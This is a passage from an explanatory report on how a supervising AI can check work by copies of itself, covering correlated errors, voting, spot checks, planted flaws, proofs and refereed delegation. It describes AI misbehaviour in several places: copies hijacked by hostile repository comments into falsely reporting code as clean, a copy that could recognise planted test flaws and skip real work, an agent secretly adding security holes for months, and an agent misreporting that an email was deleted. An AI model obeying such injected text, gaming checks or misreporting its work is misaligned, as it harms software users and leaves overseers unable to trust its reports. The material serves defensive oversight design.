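The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Suppose half of that error comes from a cause that all three copies share, such as a gap in what the model learned. On 5% of questions, this cause makes every copy wrong. On the rest, each copy is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding copies cannot bring that below 5%.

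| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI entries in a mathematics competition, uses a standard formula for this effect. If *N* attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent votes:

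*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each copy gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the problems in a hard science test. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), two models each made nine attempts at a set of mathematics problems. On 6.6% of the problems, each model found the right answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

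A majority vote is therefore a poor rule for the seven repositories. A sound copy misses a flaw 20% of the time but never reports one that isn't there, so the supervisor should take even a single "flawed" report seriously. If three copies inspect a flawed repository and their misses are independent, the majority misses the flaw 10.4% of the time, but all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. One clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.2%, and three independent ones lower it to about 0.1%. If the copies share half of their misses, three clean reports lower it only to 1.1%, and adding more copies barely helps.

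### Shared mistakes in independent programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

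Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

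In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. Many programs made the same mistake. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

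Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each. That is close to the 419 inputs on which programs in each language had failed together, so voting had removed the scattered failures in these groups but not the shared ones.

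### How often models make the same mistake

Language models tend to choose the same wrong answers even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some extra agreement is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but it makes a vote among models less reliable whatever its cause.

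When models were wrong, those from the same company agreed about two to seven percentage points more often than those from different companies on two sets of questions. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues controlled for shared developers and similar sizes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If *c* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is:

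(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 91%, the similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and includes the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

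More recent models still fail on some of the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so the true rate of shared failure may be lower.

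An error model based on how often pairs failed together predicted a rate of only about 2.3%. Pairs can be misleading because the same overlap between them can produce different majority error rates. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and every pair shares three errors. If every pair shares the same three, the majority is wrong three times. If each pair shares a different three, the three models are never all wrong at once, but the majority is wrong nine times. A supervisor that wants to know how well a vote will work therefore needs to test the whole group.

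A large panel can be worth only a few independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label 1,000 items and estimated that the judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote count alone didn't show which one.

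Copies of one model are likely to be even more alike. In an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, over half of the agents asked to build something impressive chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A shared name is harmless in itself, but it shows that copies with similar contexts can make the same choice even when they have many options.

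More thinking doesn't necessarily make copies more independent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared almost 75,000 answers from the same weights with a reasoning mode switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result, so the overall harm was smaller than this suggests. Still, a supervisor that sees two careful copies agree should not assume they would have disagreed if they were wrong.

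### A million steps without an error

Votes among copies of a single model can still remove almost every error if the errors are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used votes among copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly.

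Each move was a separate job for fresh copies of the model. The system kept asking for the next move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. This rule stops early when the copies agree and continues when they don't, whereas a fixed number of votes would use as much computation on an easy move as on a hard one.

The rule's success rate is easy to derive if there are only two possible answers, one right with probability *p* and one wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Say the right answer wins once it is *k* votes ahead, after *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability *p*^(*w*+*k*)(1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*w*(1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is, so the chance that the right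 answer wins is:

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Without voting, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

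The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each step was tiny and had one definite answer, so the software could count matching votes. Each copy received only a correct strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The errors were also close to random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often meant that the model had become confused. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If the model had been more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one, voting would have reinforced the error. For example, if it chose the right move 40% of the time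 and the same wrong move 60% of the time, the right move would win only 23% of the time when a three-vote lead was required.

Deciding whether a repository has a serious flaw is a much larger judgement, and nobody can give the copy a strategy that is sure to find every flaw. The supervisor could split some of the work into small questions with definite answers, such as whether a function checks the length of its input. Voting would then correct random slips in the answers. But if the model doesn't recognize a kind of flaw, its copies may all leave out the question that would expose it.

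### Checking an answer instead of repeating the work

A second copy could read the first copy's report and look for mistakes, rather than inspect the repository again. This may work better than asking the first copy to check itself, even though both copies have the same weights.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. They then presented the same statement, word for word, as a message from the user, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out the error when it was presented as coming from outside, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4 went from pointing out 53% of the errors to 93%.

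Setting the statement apart from the surrounding text produced part of the effect, and the label giving its source produced the rest. Models often reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling mainly made them report errors they could already work around. Each combination used only 30 problems. The errors were also planted, so the effect may be larger or smaller for mistakes a model makes itself.

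In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated code and other actions either in the conversation where they had produced them or in a fresh one. In a fresh conversation, a correct piece of code scored higher than an incorrect one 99% of the time. When a model wrote and rated the code in the same reply, this fell to 89%. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's instructions if it appeared as their own earlier work.

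Telling a model in a fresh conversation that the same model had written the code did not by itself make it more lenient. A fresh copy can therefore avoid much of the leniency that comes from judging its own earlier turn. It may still favour models from its own family when choosing between sources, as supervisors did in TrustFork.

A fresh context doesn't remove blind spots in the weights. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much these blind spots matter, using 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems. They gave models problems with proposed answers from the same model, from others in its family, or from other families. When an answer came from the same model, the checker was in effect another copy of the model that had produced it.

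The researchers measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 87.5% of the accepted answers are right (0.63/0.72), a gain of 17.5 points. But if the checker accepts wrong answers at the same 90% rate as right ones, there is no gain.

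Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models from other families. The more similar two models' answers were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes. Models that were better at solving problems were also more useful for checking other families' answers, but they did not gain more from checking their own.

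One reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, so these gains may differ in size for the largest models of late 2026.

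Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions about facts. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. So a copy that doesn't know a programming function is unsafe is unlikely to notice that another copy failed to report it.

### When copies see one another's answers

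Even if copies would make different mistakes on their own, they may stop doing so once they read one another's answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) asked 23 open-weight models a question, then told them that several other models all gave a different answer. When the others were wrong, models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without any options.

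The methods that helped models resist wrong answers also made them less likely to accept right ones, so it isn't enough to make models change their answers less often.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put a model among seven others and found that dissent helped larger models more readily. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7.1% of the time, and each dissenter lowered that rate. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted it 27.8% of the time, and a single dissenter did not lower that rate. These smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only once dissenters outnumbered its supporters.

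Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement before it. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found this with medical questions, where disagreement can indicate that a human should review the case. Agents agreed more after consulting one another, but their agreement became a less useful guide to which cases needed review.

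Discussion can still help, because a copy that has noticed something important may persuade the others. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) concludes that whether discussion beats a simple vote depends on whether members voice their disagreement. A supervisor can get the benefits of both independent answers and discussion by recording each copy's answer before any copy sees the others', and only then letting them discuss it. If a copy reported a flaw and later withdrew the report, the supervisor would still know what to check.

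### What makes a second opinion more independent

Using different prompts is the easiest change, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned different strategies to different attempts at competition problems, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not fix the problem, though it seemed likely to make the errors less similar. People do benefit somewhat from this kind of change. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's, but helped more when the person started from a different premise the second time. Rewording a prompt might also avoid a mistake that depends on a particular phrase, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but it can't supply knowledge that the weights lack.

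A different model is a better choice than another copy, but its family is a poor guide to how different its errors will be. In tests by Josef Chen on a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. The gap was even smaller on a harder set. Choosing models by how they behave can help more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diverse behaviour with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer on that test.

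The second model also has to be good enough. Adding weak models to a vote can cancel the benefit of their independence, which may partly explain why the panel of 15 did worse than its best member on Colombian law.

Different tools can expose errors that every copy would make if it relied only on reading. Chen and colleagues note that models that have corrected themselves successfully have usually relied on something external, such as the result of running a program. A tool helps only if it provides new information. Changing the programming language made little difference in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where many programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

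A second copy with the same weights can still help if it examines different evidence. If both copies read the same files, a hostile comment in them may hijack both. A copy that instead watches how the program behaves when it runs may never see the comment, and it may notice a flaw that is hard to recognize in the code. Anthropic found that copies also find different things when they search in different ways. A coordinated group of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while separate agents on the same model, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21. Only 12 appeared on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the coordinated group missed. The two groups had different instructions and computing budgets, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

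A supervisor also has to decide how many votes to give its copies. For random slips like those in the Towers of Hanoi, it can count each copy separately. For a mistake that comes from the weights or from a document all the copies have read, it should count them as one source. Otherwise, five copies that share a blind spot would outvote two different models that both found the flaw.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes a two-stage vote for such cases. Each family of models first settles on one answer, and the families then vote with equal weight. The five copies would get one vote, and the two other models would win if they came from different families. This works only if each family is right more often than not, and it makes no difference when the families are all the same size. It also can't help a supervisor that can consult only copies of itself. If three of those copies read the code and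 a fourth tests the running program, the supervisor has closer to two sources than four.

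## How can it check work without redoing it?

Having another copy inspect the fourth repository takes as much work as the first inspection, and the second copy may miss the same flaw. The supervisor can often check with less work by examining a random part of the repository, asking for results that are easy to verify, having two copies dispute an answer before a referee, or looking for evidence that the subordinate played no part in producing.

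### Spot checks

Suppose the fourth copy's report lists 1,000 functions and states for each one whether it checks the length of its input. Twenty of the entries are false. If the supervisor checks each entry with probability 10%, it misses all twenty about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so it catches at least one 88% of the time. With *k* false entries and a probability *c* of checking each one, the chance of catching at least one is:

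1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

If only one entry is false, the chance of catching it is *c*, or 10%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry, the supervisor needs to check about 14% of the entries when twenty are false, but 95% when only one is. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* points out that checking a small sample assumes that wrong outputs are relatively frequent if they occur at all.

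The supervisor should choose the sample only after the copy has submitted everything, since a copy that knew which entries would be checked could do only those properly. If the full record is too large to send, the copy can first send a fingerprint of it and then reveal the entries the supervisor asks for. If the copy changes an entry in the meantime, that entry won't match the fingerprint.

Where the supervisor checks also matters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* samples a model's internal values to check whether a server ran the right model. The paper first considers checking single values at random, but when the server has used a different model, the inconsistencies typically appear only in the later layers, so a random check of an early layer would usually pass. The final method starts from one of the model's outputs and works backwards to the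 input, checking one value in each layer against the values that feed into it. In the experiments, this always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently from the right one.

A supervisor can work backward from a conclusion that affects the release, finding the observation behind it and then opening the file that the observation came from. Random checks of minor facts might miss that evidence.

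### Planted tasks

Another kind of spot check uses tasks whose answers the supervisor already knows. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) studies projects that spread a large computation over many people's computers, where some participants might claim credit for work they haven't done. To defend against this, the organizer can work out a few answers in advance and hide those tasks, called ringers, among the rest. A participant who skips tasks will probably skip some ringers.

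Suppose the supervisor plants ten known flaws among the functions in the fourth repository. If a copy skips 30% of the functions and finds every planted flaw in the others, it will miss at least one of the ten 97% of the time. But a copy that can recognize the planted flaws can examine those functions, skip others, and get a perfect score. Even a copy that recognizes only 80% of them overlooks each one just 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so the supervisor catches it 46% of the time.

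A planted flaw may stand out because its style differs from the code around it, or because it is a famous bug that the model saw in training. The supervisor also has the same weights as the copy, so it won't invent kinds of flaws that the model doesn't know about. Old flaws that human engineers found and fixed are better, and the supervisor can put one back into a duplicate of the repository.

Planting flaws in the real repository is also a better test than using the practice repositories in the earlier example, which didn't contain the attacker's instructions. A copy that obeys an order to report "clean" will leave out the planted flaws as well as the real one. But the attacker can write a narrower order, such as a comment claiming that the missing check on the login page is a known false alarm. The hijacked copy would then report all ten planted flaws and leave out the real one.

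### Results that are easier to check than to produce

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, like completed Sudoku grids. The product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, is another example. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose a copy has to multiply these two matrices:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4]  and  *B* = [5 6; 7 8]

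The copy reports that the product *AB* is *C* = [19 22; 43 51], where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 50. To test the answer, the supervisor picks a random column *r* of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by *B*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two are equal.

| Random column *r* | *B* times *r* | *A* times that | *C* times *r* | Error found? |
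|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Half of the possible columns expose the error, and for larger matrices at least half always do. To see why, let *D* be the difference between *C* and the true product, and take a row of *D* that contains a nonzero number *d*. The test misses the error only if *D* times *r* is zero, which requires this row's total to be zero. Once the other entries of *r* are fixed, the entry that multiplies *d* determines whether the total includes *d*. The totals with and without *d* differ, so at most one of them can be zero.

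Each round therefore misses a wrong answer at most half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh random columns, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, those 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, while multiplying the matrices the usual way takes a trillion.

The test can't show that *A* and *B* contained the right data. If the copy loaded last year's sales figures by mistake and multiplied them correctly, the answer will pass every round. The comparison also has to allow for small differences if the computer rounds its numbers.

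When a copy inspects a program and reports a flaw, it can include an input that crashes the program, and the supervisor can run that input instead of repeating the inspection. This doesn't work for a report that the program is "clean", because no single input can confirm a claim about every input.

### What tests leave out

The usual compromise is to run the program on many inputs and check the results. Tests take little compute, and when the supervisor's own software runs them, a persuasive explanation from the copy can't change the results. But a test covers only the inputs it includes. A program that fails only on inputs longer than 65,535 characters will pass if the longest test input has 300.

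In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which each passing fix failed but the known correct fix worked. The success rate fell to 58.2% after this search, which overturned nearly a third of the passing fixes. Some of those fixes may differ from the correct one only in behaviour that the original problem left unspecified, in which case the true share of bad fixes is smaller.

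Tests that agents write for themselves add another source of error. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 proposed fixes for 619 programming problems to evaluate such tests. They point out that a set of tests can correctly reject the faulty program and accept one correct fix, yet still accept a wrong fix or reject a different correct one. A copy that misunderstands its task may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its program will then pass them.

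### What a computer-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every input at once. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The supervisor doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a sound kernel rejects any attempt to prove a false theorem, even one from a hijacked copy. This makes proofs one of the few checks that work as well against attackers as against mistakes.

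But the kernel checks only the formal statement, and somebody has to translate what the supervisor wanted into that statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One plausible translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another is true but trivial, because comparing a point with itself satisfies it. In a pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning.

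*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) considers a translator that writes "prime" where the original had "odd". Lean accepts the translation if it is well formed, because Lean has no access to the original sentence.

Even carefully prepared collections of problems contain such errors. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problem statements from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 with a mechanical proof of a fault, for example that a statement had a counterexample or that nothing could satisfy its conditions. Many of the variants overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate.

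Several warnings came from Lean's unusual arithmetic. For the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose a copy uses these numbers to prove that "capacity minus space used" never falls below zero. The theorem would be true even of a program that overfills its storage every time.

Mathematicians have learned to check the statement first. When the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on a Lean users' forum, that someone who knew the problem first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

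For software, the formal statement is a specification of what the program should do. In one problem Ma and colleagues used, a charting tool cut off part of a graph. Their specification required the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by always drawing an enormous frame.

Ma and colleagues found that writing the specification was the hard part. Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of problems without a specification and about 95% when given a correct one, but writing its own didn't improve its results. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI agents. The most common fault was leaving out part of what the program had to do while describing the rest correctly.

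These proofs also depend on assumptions about code outside the part being checked. Ma and colleagues wrote axioms to describe the existing functions that each fix relied on, and they tested these axioms on many inputs but did not prove them. The proofs were also about a version of the fix written in the verifier's own language, which had to be checked separately against the Python code.

The checker itself can be faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean FRO, 2026), a release notice from the organization that maintains Lean, describes a more serious bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A separately written checker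 called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and the engineer who discovered the kernel bug showed that a single proof could exploit both. Both programs now have fixes. Running two checkers is a good defence against accidental errors, but an attacker can study both and look for a bug in each.

For the seven repositories, proofs could rule out specific kinds of flaw in specific functions, such as reading past the end of a file. "No serious flaw" is too vague to prove, and any list of flaws used in its place may omit one that the code contains.

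### Refereed delegation

Long computations often have no shortcut like the one for matrices. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a weak computer can still get the right answer by giving the same computation to several powerful ones, as long as at least one of them is honest.

Suppose two copies each add up eight numbers and keep a record of the running total. They report different answers, 31 and 32.

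| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Copy A's total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| Copy B's total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 26 | 32 |

The supervisor acts as referee and asks both copies for their total after step 4, the halfway point. Both answer 9, so their totals must first differ in the second half. It then asks about step 6 and step 5, and they disagree on both, so they started step 5 with the same total and finished it with different ones. The supervisor adds 9 and 5, gets 14, and knows that copy B is wrong.

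Each question halves the part of the computation in dispute, so narrowing a million steps down to one takes about 20 questions. In a real program, the copies would send fingerprints of everything in the program's memory instead of a running total. Copy B can't avoid detection by lying about the earlier steps. It agreed with copy A at the start and disagrees at the end, so at some point it must claim that a single step turns an agreed state into a wrong one.

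A vote among seven copies fails if four of them give the same wrong answer. With a referee, a single honest copy can defeat the other six because it wins every dispute. But at least one copy must be honest, because no dispute arises if all the copies report the same false answer. If they report different false answers, the referee may expose one and accept another.

The computation must also be reproducible, or two honest copies could disagree because of rounding. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to training and running AI models and wrote software that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. On larger GPUs, this increased the running time of models with one billion and eight billion parameters by about 60% to 125%. Even with everything done twice, the method took less than ten times as much computation as the original task. They estimated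 that a cryptographic proof then took at least 10,000 times as much.

*Verde* resolves a disagreement about training in two stages. The referee first finds the training step where the results diverge, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. In the first stage, it asks for up to about 100 fingerprints at once instead of repeatedly halving the range of steps, because fingerprints are short and this takes fewer rounds. The referee only has to repeat one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

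The companies doing the training need to save its intermediate states. For a model with eight billion parameters, saving 20 states takes a few hundred gigabytes, and settling a dispute then means repeating less than 6% of the training. Saving 100 states cuts the repeated share to about 1% but takes a few terabytes.

*TAO* (2025) does not require identical results. It also narrows the dispute to one operation, but then checks whether the difference is larger than rounding could explain. If the theoretical limit on rounding error is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes using limits based on past measurements.

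*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that similar methods already protect blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism. A participant posts a result, and it becomes final unless somebody disputes it within a limited time. The full procedure is needed only when someone disputes a result, so most results take little work to confirm. A supervisor could use the same arrangement, as long as another copy was actually checking the results.

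Refereed delegation protects a supervisor less than the word "honest" suggests. An honest copy carries out the computation correctly, and for a language model that includes obeying a hostile comment it reads. Both copies will then write "clean", as a re-run of a hijacked copy would, and the referee will have no disagreement to resolve. Arun and colleagues warn that the machines must also be unlikely to suffer related faults, which can happen when they share a data centre.

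### Evidence for claims about the world

The methods for checking a computation apply only to results that were computed. Walfish and Blumberg note that a checker must know the program, the input and the claimed output to verify a proof that the program ran correctly. To check whether a customer approved a change, or whether a freezer stayed below −18 °C overnight, the supervisor has no program to rerun and needs evidence from another source.

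For the freezer, this could be a second thermometer that sends its readings straight to the supervisor. When the agent Ash reported that a secret email was gone, its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and saw that the email was still there. Ash had reset its local setup, which couldn't affect the mailbox on the website. In the seven repositories, the harness can log every file a copy opens. If the copy reports that it read all 4,000 files and the log shows 300, the supervisor knows the report is false.

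The log is useful because the copy can't write to it. A progress file that the copy keeps, a database entry it created, or an email from an account it controls would only repeat the copy's own claims. Before counting something as confirmation, the supervisor should find out who could have changed it.

A check's independence can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose 2% of a copy's reports about the freezer are false, and the second thermometer confirms every true report but also 5% of the false ones. After a confirmation, the chance that a report is false drops from 2% to 0.1%. But suppose a fault in the shared network causes half of the false reports and also makes the thermometer appear to confirm them. The chance then drops only to 1.1%, even though the thermometer itself is as accurate as before.

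Outside evidence may also cover only part of what the supervisor wants to know. A supervisor can use a log of opened files to prove that a copy didn't do the work, but not that the copy understood what it read. An attacker who has altered the harness can also forge the log.

### When a check is worth its price

No supervisor can check everything. A simple rule is to make a check if the chance that the report is false, multiplied by the loss that the check would prevent, is greater than the price of the check. Most checks find only some errors, so the full rule includes *d*, the chance that the check finds the error if there is one:

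*p* × *d* × *L* > price

Here *p* is the chance that the report is false and *L* is the loss avoided by finding out in time. The price should include delays and the work of investigating false alarms.

In the seven-repository example, a clean report left a 2.2% chance of a flaw if only honest mistakes were possible, and a 10% chance if an attacker had hijacked every copy inspecting a flawed repository. Suppose releasing a flawed program would cost $500,000. The table compares three checks of one repository, using invented prices and detection rates and assuming no false alarms. The first detection rate assumes that the copies share half their misses.

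| Check | Price | Missed flaws it finds | Expected saving, honest mistakes only | Expected saving, fully aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy reads the same files | $50 | 44% (none if hijacked) | $4,800 | $0 |
| Another copy attacks the running program without reading the files | $400 | 50% | $5,400 | $25,000 |
| A human expert reviews the code | $15,000 | 95% | $10,300 | $47,500 |

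Both of the checks that take less work are clearly worth making if mistakes are the only concern. Having another copy read the same files doesn't help against a targeted attack, because that copy reads the same hostile comment. If the supervisor can make only one of the two checks, it should test the running program.

The human expert is too expensive if only honest mistakes are possible, but becomes worth hiring when there is more than about a 12% chance that an attacker has hijacked the copy inspecting a flawed repository. This assumes that the supervisor hasn't made either of the cheaper checks. Testing the running program first would halve the chance that an honest mistake had left a flaw, so the expert's review would then save less.

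Some of the repositories need more scrutiny than others. A program that handles payments has a higher *L* than one that draws charts, and a repository that accepts code from strangers has a higher *p*. Timing affects *L* too, since a flaw found after the release may already have done most of its damage.

An attacker who knows the rule can plant the flaw in whichever repository looks too safe or too unimportant to check. The supervisor can make this riskier for the attacker by giving every repository some chance of an expert review, even when the rule wouldn't justify one.

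## Can it tell a hacked copy from a mistaken one, and what should it do next?

Suppose an expert review finds a serious flaw in the fourth repository, which the fourth copy had reported as "clean". The supervisor now knows the report was false, but not why. If the copy overlooked the flaw, the supervisor can correct that one verdict and run the inspection again. If an attacker controlled the copy, every file it wrote, every message it sent and every password it could read is suspect too.

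Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario, set in 2028, in which a developer discovers that its coding agent has been adding security holes to software for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so companies and the government have to treat every system updated in that time as compromised. If the agent had only made mistakes, there would be bugs to fix but no reason to throw away the rest of its work.

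A false report is some evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, a sound copy misses a flaw 20% of the time, while a copy hijacked to report "clean" always misses it. A false "clean" therefore multiplies the odds of a hijack by five. If the supervisor had put the chance of a hijack at 2%, it rises to about 9%, and a starting chance of 10% rises to about 36%. An honest mistake is still more likely in both cases. Asking the copy whether it was hijacked doesn't help much, because a hijacked copy can give the same reassuring answer as a sound one.

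### Running the task again

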